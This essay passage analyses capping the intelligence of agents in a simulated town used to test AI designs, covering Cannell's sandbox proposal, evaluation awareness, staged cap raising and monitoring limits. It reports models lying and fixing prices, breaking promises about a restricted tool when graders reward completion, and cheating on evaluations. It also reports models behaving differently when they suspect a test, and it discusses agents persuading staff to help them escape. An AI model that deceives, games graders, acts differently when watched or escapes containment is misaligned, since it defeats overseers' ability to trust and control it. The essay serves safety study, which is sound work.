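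The inflated experimental effects would matter to anyone planning a real trial. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect size. If a simulation exaggerates the effect 4.9 times, researchers who rely on it will recruit only about 1/24 of the people they need.

### Pupils who won't stay wrong

Simulated pupils need a low cap on intelligence, and they must make specific mistakes. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will work out 52 − 38 as 26. A trainee teacher can practise on a simulated version of this child only if it keeps making that mistake until somebody explains the method properly.

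*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* examines 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, all of which contained at least one lapse from the assigned profile. In the subtraction lessons, 67% of the lapses involved knowledge the pupil shouldn't have had. In another 12%, the pupil noticed its own misconception or learned when it was supposed to stay the same. The researchers then gave the same model the questions that had caused lapses. It lapsed 62% of the time when given the question alone and 90% when the prompt included the earlier conversation. Testing a pupil with isolated questions would therefore overstate how well the cap works.

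More capable models generally lapsed less, which fits the idea that playing a limited person well takes ability. Extra reasoning didn't consistently help, and it slightly increased GPT-5.5's lapses in conversation.

Simulated students are particularly unrealistic in how they respond to feedback. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that the seven models it tested dropped the misconception and worked out the right answer after any corrective signal. A trainee teacher who practised on such pupils could easily conclude that a muddled explanation works as well as a clear one.

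*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving each simulated pupil an "epistemic boundary", a list of the ideas and methods the pupil can use at a given moment and the gaps and misconceptions behind its errors. On other topics, the pupil should still perform at its assumed level, without using expert shortcuts or answering at random. Such a list is practical to write for one lesson, but not for everything a simulated townsperson might discuss in a lifetime.

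Another approach is to train a model on specific mistakes. *Embracing Imperfection* (2025), which found that models overestimate weaker pupils, describes an earlier project that catalogued 20 common errors in rearranging equations and trained models on examples of them. This can produce realistic mistakes, but only those that somebody has already catalogued. Wrong answers alone also don't make a simulated child convincing. *StudentSim* (2026) cites teachers who found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

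### Models that have read only old texts

Operators who want to simulate a town from a particular period can train its model only on texts written by then. This should work better than telling a modern model to forget what happened later. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites evidence that models recall economic figures from their training even when told to use only information available before a certain date.

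*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes several such models besides its own. Economic historians trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, on 80 billion tokens of text. Another model was trained on London texts from 1800–1875, but it sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which scanning left in its sources. A later model from the same line of work, with 13 billion parameters, contains information from after its cutoff date.

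Modern knowledge can also get in when developers teach a model to follow instructions, because the examples they use are recent. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a modern model, GPT-5-nano, to keep only "timeless" examples. The prompt classifies a statement about version 18 of React, a web programming tool, as timeless because the fact won't go out of date. But React 18 came out in 2022, so training on that statement would teach a model with a 2010 cutoff about software released 12 years later. A better filter would check whether anyone could have known the fact at the cutoff date.

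Even a perfect cutoff does more to limit what the society knows than what each person knows. Every farmer in a simulated 1913 town might know chemistry that only a few specialists understood at the time. The farmers may also talk like journalists, because the model learned from what people of the period published rather than from what they said at home.

### The people a ceiling removes

A safety ceiling may exclude exceptional people whom a realistic cap would allow. Suppose the town's operators set a ceiling two standard deviations above the human mean, or 130 on an IQ scale. If ability follows a bell curve, the ceiling affects about 23 of the 1,000 residents. Lowering their scores to 130 reduces the town's average by only about 0.13 points, so anyone who compared averages would miss the change. But the most able of 1,000 people would typically score about 149, so the ceiling would lower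 that person's score by about 19 points. It would also prevent any invention that requires someone at 137.5, which about six residents could otherwise have made.

How much limiting the residents' intelligence matters depends on how the town makes progress. Residents who share their findings may still complete an invention that divides into small steps, but not one that requires a single person to understand the whole problem. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to who will invent something or lead others, because luck and opportunity matter too.

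Leadership may depend more on persuasion than on reasoning. A resident would also need to be persuasive to get the staff to help it escape, so cautious operators have a reason to cap this skill. A cap may remove the residents most likely to start a political movement or a religion, and a study of how such movements spread would then be seriously misleading.

A simulated town can lack exceptional people even if nobody caps its residents' intelligence. Huang and colleagues measured spread in choices, survey answers and personal traits, not intelligence. If intelligence narrowed in the same way, to 70% of the human spread, about two residents in 1,000 would have an IQ above 130, instead of 23. At 53%, most towns of 1,000 would have nobody above 130.

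A cap that copies human limits can also be safe if the containment threshold, X, is at least about 164 on the IQ scale. At 164, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 residents stay below X, so the operators can copy the whole human range without losing realism.

If X is only 130, keeping the natural spread of ability would require the operators to lower the average by about 34 points, which would change every resident. Lowering only the residents above 130 would do much less damage to realism, but it requires precise control over each resident's ability, which prompts, filters and smaller models don't provide. If the operators leave a 15-point margin for error, the ceiling falls to 115 and affects about 159 residents instead of 23.

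## Simulations that test advanced AI or produce inventions

Capping the residents' intelligence too tightly costs a simulated town some accuracy if it was built to forecast shopping habits, but may defeat its whole purpose if it was built to test a new kind of AI or find medicines. For those last two purposes, a workable cap exists only if the purpose threshold, Y, is below the containment threshold, X.

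### How much room a cap has

Suppose the operators of the 1,000-person town put X at about 130 on an IQ scale, a crude but convenient measure. If the town is a game whose shopkeepers need only 90, any cap between 90 and 130 works. If it has to discover medicines that human chemists have failed to find, probably no cap works. The same seems true if the developers of an AI design are testing how it behaves at 200, the level they intend to run it at, because Y then appears to be 200.

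Where a gap seems to exist, the operators know its edges only roughly. Suppose they estimate X at 130 with a standard error of 15 and Y at 115 with a standard error of 10, and that the errors are independent and follow bell curves. The chance that Y is below X is about 80%, but a cap halfway between the two estimates has only a 53% chance of being both above Y and below X. If the operators want to be 98% sure of staying below X, they must set the cap at 100, which leaves about a 7% chance that the agents can do the job.

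Better isolation can raise X, and a narrower purpose can lower Y, though Y can fall further for some purposes than for others. A mediocre chemist who doesn't find the cure has produced nothing, but a mediocre version of an AI might still reveal something about the full version. Most of the hope for capped testing depends on that possibility.

### Judging an uncapped system from a capped one

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell proposes testing designs for artificial minds many times, in worlds of varying complexity, and looking for regularities. Enough runs could support "alignment scaling theories", which would predict how a design behaves after its developers release it and scale it up. Human judges first score agents in situations where agents want different things and one agent's choice matters to the others. The operators then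 train narrow AI helpers to predict the judges' ratings, and with these helpers they can score far more situations than people could watch.

Cannell expects the agents to begin by pursuing their own power, because this helps them learn, and to become altruistic as they mature. A design that produces altruistic adults may therefore look bad in childhood, so one bad score isn't a reason to reject it.

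A good score is also hard to interpret, since an agent may behave well only because it can't think of a way to misbehave. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a 2026 commentary on the developers' own safety documents, describes a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 earned significantly more than earlier models, partly by lying and fixing prices. At one point it promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then debated whether to pay it. If a capped shopkeeper in the town never fixes prices, it might be honest or it might never have thought of the idea, and its accounts would look the same either way.

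Extrapolation can go wrong even when the data fit a straight line. Suppose that agents at four rising levels of ability harm their neighbours for gain in 20%, 14%, 8% and 2% of the cases where they could. The line through these figures reaches zero before the next level. More capable agents may be kinder. It may also be that agents at every level would do harm in 20% of cases if they felt unobserved, but behave perfectly whenever they suspect a test, which they do in 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% of cases respectively. Both explanations fit the figures exactly, but under the second, agents that leave the simulation would do harm in 20% of cases rather than almost none.

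In a footnote, Cannell attributes an agent's ability to the amount of learning it has done, the data it has learned from and the design of its mind. The simulations are meant to find the best design while limiting learning and especially data. A good result carries over to the real world only if altruism comes mostly from the design and survives when the developers supply much more learning and data.

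### What happens to conduct as training continues

Evidence from a single training run gives a reason to doubt this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 did what its developers intended or what it expected its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward. The versions came from different points in a run that trained o3's capabilities by trial and reward, without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

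In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A later version broke it 87% and 9% of the time. Averaged over the two beliefs, promise-breaking rose from 32% to 48%, but the gap between the two grew almost fivefold, from 16 to 78 percentage points. Operators who measured only how often the model broke promises would have missed most of the change.

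The same trend appeared in the average of 14 coding tests, where the disputed preferences were harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, also describes a late version of the model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

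These comparisons vary the stage of training, which is different from raising a cap. The late version had both more ability and more practice at pleasing graders, and the results can't separate the effects of the two. Agents whose scores never feed back into their training, such as those in Cannell's worlds, might not learn to please graders. Even so, conduct changed a great deal between versions from a single training run of one model. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that trial-and-reward training can also amplify conduct that depends on being watched.

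*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to varying a cap on intelligence. It compares the same models at low and high reasoning effort and measures how often they exploit loopholes in a task. Exploitation was slightly more common at high effort, although the size of the effect differed substantially between models. If this pattern holds for simulated residents, testing them with limited reasoning would somewhat understate how often they would cheat with more.

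Comparisons between different models show no such link. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models 475 test runs each on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. Detected cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute attributed the differences largely to how developers had trained the models. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones. Since all five were frontier models, the result is weak evidence about the much larger jump from a capped resident to a superhuman system.

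### Agents that recognise the test

An agent can also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model records of tests and of real use and having it rate how test-like each one is. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a 2025 study of nine models described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on those tasks.

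More capable models are generally better at detecting evaluations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 records, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones, with Google's scores rising from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, and a model might never consider the question otherwise. The scores also depend on the models answering honestly, which nobody has checked.

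*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examines 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and finds that the difference between a model's internal activity during tests and during ordinary use grows with its size along a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six of its open models distinguished tests from ordinary use internally. A cap on size should therefore make residents less likely to recognize the town as a test. That helps containment, but the test then runs under a condition that won't hold for the uncapped system.

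Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Anthropic did find an effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals associated with fake or suspicious material, it misbehaved more in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement.

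Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones. They heeded the warning in 61% of attempts where they correctly guessed what the test was measuring, but in only 23% of attempts where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, apparently because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct test scores by assuming that models always look better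 in tests than they are.

OpenAI found that by the end of o3's capabilities training, a model's reasoning about its test could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it had concluded it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

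According to Infobae, OpenAI also warned that an environment realistic for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If so, operators who raise the cap must also keep improving the town. They can't tell whether a change in conduct then comes from the new agents or the new surroundings, but they can partly separate the two effects by also running the old agents in the improved town.

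Cannell's worlds would avoid much of this by raising agents that have never heard of computers. But a developer who approves a design will train a new agent on the real world's knowledge, and that agent will learn about AI tests. The simulation can't show how an agent of that design behaves once it learns that earlier versions were raised to be tested.

### Power without extra ability

Cannell's programme ends with a trial in which the winning agent, newly powerful, must choose between sacrificing itself for the others and ruling them. This addresses a different weakness of ordinary tests, which is that agents with little power have few chances to abuse it. Because the winner's intelligence and knowledge of our world can stay the same throughout, the operators can learn something about how power affects the design without raising the cap on intelligence.

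Cannell proposes a second measurement at the same moment. The operators run several worlds side by side, copy out the agents that lost, including dead ones, and ask them which winner's world they would like to live in again. The operators can then judge a winner's conduct by the preferences of the agents it affected. However, every agent copied out learns that there is a world outside the simulation, so the operators couldn't put it in another test without spoiling that test.

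Each world produces only one winner, and doing so takes a whole simulated history. If the operators ran 20 worlds and all 20 winners chose the sacrifice, they could be 95% confident only that the rate of selfish choices was below about 14%. That would be a poor basis for releasing a design whose first selfish choice could be irreversible.

A fixed end date can also make a trial less realistic. Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), proposed testing AI designs inside a learned model of the real world. An agent there might discover that it was in a simulation and offer to work for the people watching if they manipulated its world in its favour. To remove the motive, Hibbard would define the agent's goals so that nothing after a fixed end date mattered to it, and nobody would look at the results until the run was over. Near that date, however, the agent would no longer behave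 like one with a future, so Hibbard suggested setting the date later than the period of interest.

That can require a great deal of extra time. If an agent discounts the future by 5% a year and expects every year to be equally good, an end date n years away removes a share

0.95ⁿ

of the value it would otherwise see ahead. The share is 60% with ten years left and falls below 1% only with 90 years left. By that standard, only the first ten years of the town's century would be a fair test.

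### Realism against escape

Peter McCluskey reviewed Cannell's plan in *Blog post review* (2022). McCluskey found it promising and was fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that was their top priority, but worried that they would give up some security for other goals, especially the realism that a test of alignment needs.

McCluskey thought a small village would probably be enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but not to show how an agent treats people outside its own group. Testing that takes a bigger society, which needs more computing. McCluskey also assumed that the agent's neighbours would be less capable than humans, and a commenter on the review objected that the test is useless unless they are intelligent and humanlike. The commenter has a point, because people who treat dolls badly may treat other people well, and vice versa. But if every neighbour has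 to be roughly human, the test needs a whole population near the containment threshold instead of one agent.

A harder problem is giving the agent enough resources to test its ambition. An agent might seem modest only because its world offers little to gain. McCluskey therefore thought that most simulated worlds should appear to offer astronomical amounts of computing power. The agent might then try to use a planet-sized computer that the host couldn't run. Either the agent would discover the deception or the simulation would shut down, and McCluskey guessed that it would naturally shut down. In that case, the test would end just as the agent began to do what the developers most needed to see.

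An agent with long-term plans might behave well throughout a simulation because drastic action would only be worthwhile with more computing power than the simulation offers. Until then, it might cooperate with its neighbours. This requires no deception, and an inspection of its thoughts might find only a willingness to wait. It would act differently outside the simulation because it would have different options.

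McCluskey gave a less than 1% chance that something about the simulation would prevent an agent from rapidly improving itself when the same agent would do so outside. That seems too low for Cannell's design. Its worlds deliberately lack computers, and the agents' minds run outside the simulated physics, so the agents can't build better hardware for themselves. The real world has both the hardware and published research on how to use it. McCluskey also argued that intelligence needs too much computing for an agent in a box to become godlike. That argument has weakened since 2022, as the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply.

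Cannell's final trial partly answers these objections, because the designers can use magic to offer an agent almost anything they can describe. They can't easily offer more intelligence, since a spell that really made the winner cleverer would break the cap on intelligence.

### Inventions from a world with other laws

Brown's 1999 objection that an AI raised on simplified physics would be of little help with real problems was a reply to Joseph Sterlynne, who thought that builders could make a universe similar enough to ours to contain the same problem. An AI could work on it there without knowing about any real people or places it might interfere with. Brown answered that careful measurements in such a world would give strange results. The AI might find that light usually refracts one way but sometimes in others, and conclude that nature is complicated.

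Such errors matter more when an invention relies on more physical effects. If the simulation gets each effect right 95% of the time, independently, an invention that relies on 20 effects has a 36% chance of working outside the simulation, and one that relies on 100 has a 0.6% chance. A list of candidate drugs with a 36% success rate would still be extremely valuable if chemists tested them. The simulation would be much less likely to produce a working design for an aircraft engine, which relies on many more effects.

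Mathematical results from a simulation also hold in the real world, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the laws of physics. Most computer science carries over too. But a simulated town adds least to research in these subjects. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents didn't need a simulated planet, and Station's agents could study machine learning without one. Computing is also the first thing that designers of a safe world want to leave out.

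One critic of Cannell's 2010 post argued that anyone who could build such a world, with designed minds in it, would have little left to learn by running it. This is too pessimistic, because someone can know a system's rules without knowing what follows from them. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries. A second critic objected that even a cure for cancer from the simulation was unlikely to work in our world, and that its political lessons might not apply either.

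Altering the world for safety makes this worse. The 2010 post considered holding back the simulation's computers, which Cannell admitted had a cost. It also considered openly religious worlds, where a false god could steer people away from dangerous truths. A reader wondered how much this would slow their science, since "God made it that way" can answer any difficult question. Such answers might delay discoveries by a constant factor or stop them altogether at some level.

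In the 2022 version, the simulation produces a tested design for a mind, so its inhabitants don't have to invent anything that works in the real world, and magic is enough to test their inventiveness. Developers would then train an agent of the same design on real science and let it invent things. This avoids Brown's objection, but the valuable work happens outside the capped world, where the cap can't protect anyone.

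A cap on agents' intelligence during the work itself would exclude much of what AI has recently achieved. The Navier–Stokes proof may be one example, although weaker agents might have found it with more time. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown security flaws in open-source software, and that people confirmed all of them. An agent that can find flaws experts have missed also has the skill to find them in its own host.

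A cap leaves more room for invention in chemistry, because a resident might be a superb chemist and a hopeless programmer. Filtering experiments that removed medicine from a model while keeping biology suggest that developers could arrange this to some extent. A capped town of inventors is therefore easiest to justify when its limits are high for the subject it studies and very low for software and persuasion. Its operators would still have to decide whether to make a compound that no human chemist understands.

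### Raising the cap in stages

Operators who don't know where the thresholds are can begin with very limited agents and raise the cap a little at a time. This works well for finding Y, because they can stop at the first level that is good enough.

Raising the cap gradually works much less well for X. Suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and that agents escape as soon as they are above it. Operators who raise the cap from 100 to 150 have a 50% chance of crossing X, whether they do it in one jump or in 50 small steps. Small steps help only because the agents will be less far above X when something goes wrong, and because operators have more chances to notice a warning. Each safe step also makes the next step of the same size riskier. The first ten-point step has a 10% chance of crossing X. After the town has run safely at 150, another ten-point step has a 20% chance,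 and after it has run safely at 180, the chance is 50%.

A stage is most informative when operators use it to compare designs at the same level, since a design that does worse than its rivals in identical worlds probably deserves less trust. It can also reveal faults in the town while the residents are too limited to exploit them fully. Passing a stage is weaker evidence. Suppose developers test 100 designs, of which ten are altruistic and always pass, while each of the other 90 has a 30% chance of passing. After one stage, ten good designs and about 27 bad ones remain. If later stages are independent tests, only two or three bad designs will survive the third, and about 80% of the survivors will be good. But if those 27 passed because they recognised the test, they may pass every later stage, leaving the share of good designs at 27%.

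Raising the cap makes this second outcome more likely, because more capable models recognise tests more easily. It also gives agents new options, so a resident that was honest only because it couldn't deceive its neighbours may become able to deceive them. OpenAI, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), says it wants models to behave as intended in "far more situations than we can ever test". It combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use and AI auditors that search for failures, and considers the combination stronger evidence than any one method. Operators of a simulated town can do something similar at every stage, but they have no real use to monitor until they release an agent.

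The operators should decide when to stop before they start, because once they have invested in nine stages, they will be tempted to explain away a warning in the tenth. They should stop on reaching Y, since further increases add risk without serving the purpose. They should also stop at any sign that the agents' conduct depends on oversight. To check for this, they can present the same choice with and without a visible supervisor, and stop raising the cap if the difference grows from one stage to the next. They should also stop if ability rises faster than they expected, because the next step may raise it more than expected too.

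Each stage also requires people who can follow what the agents are thinking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Brown estimated in 1999 that three to five specialists could probably keep up with one AI that had an IQ of 100 and thought at human speed, if they had an easy way to read its thoughts. If the AI had an IQ of 200 and thought at ten times human speed, it would be hard to find enough people who understood it. For the town's 1,000 residents, the first estimate implies 3,000 to 5,000 specialists, or 3.6 to 6 million if the town runs at 1,200 times real time.

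A realistic staff could read only a sample. If a harmful plan appears in 20 separate thoughts and the staff read a random 1% of all thoughts, they have an 18% chance of seeing any of it, and they would still have to recognise it. Slowing the town down would let them read a larger share. If they still can't understand the residents, they have no good grounds for raising the cap again, however well the last stage went.
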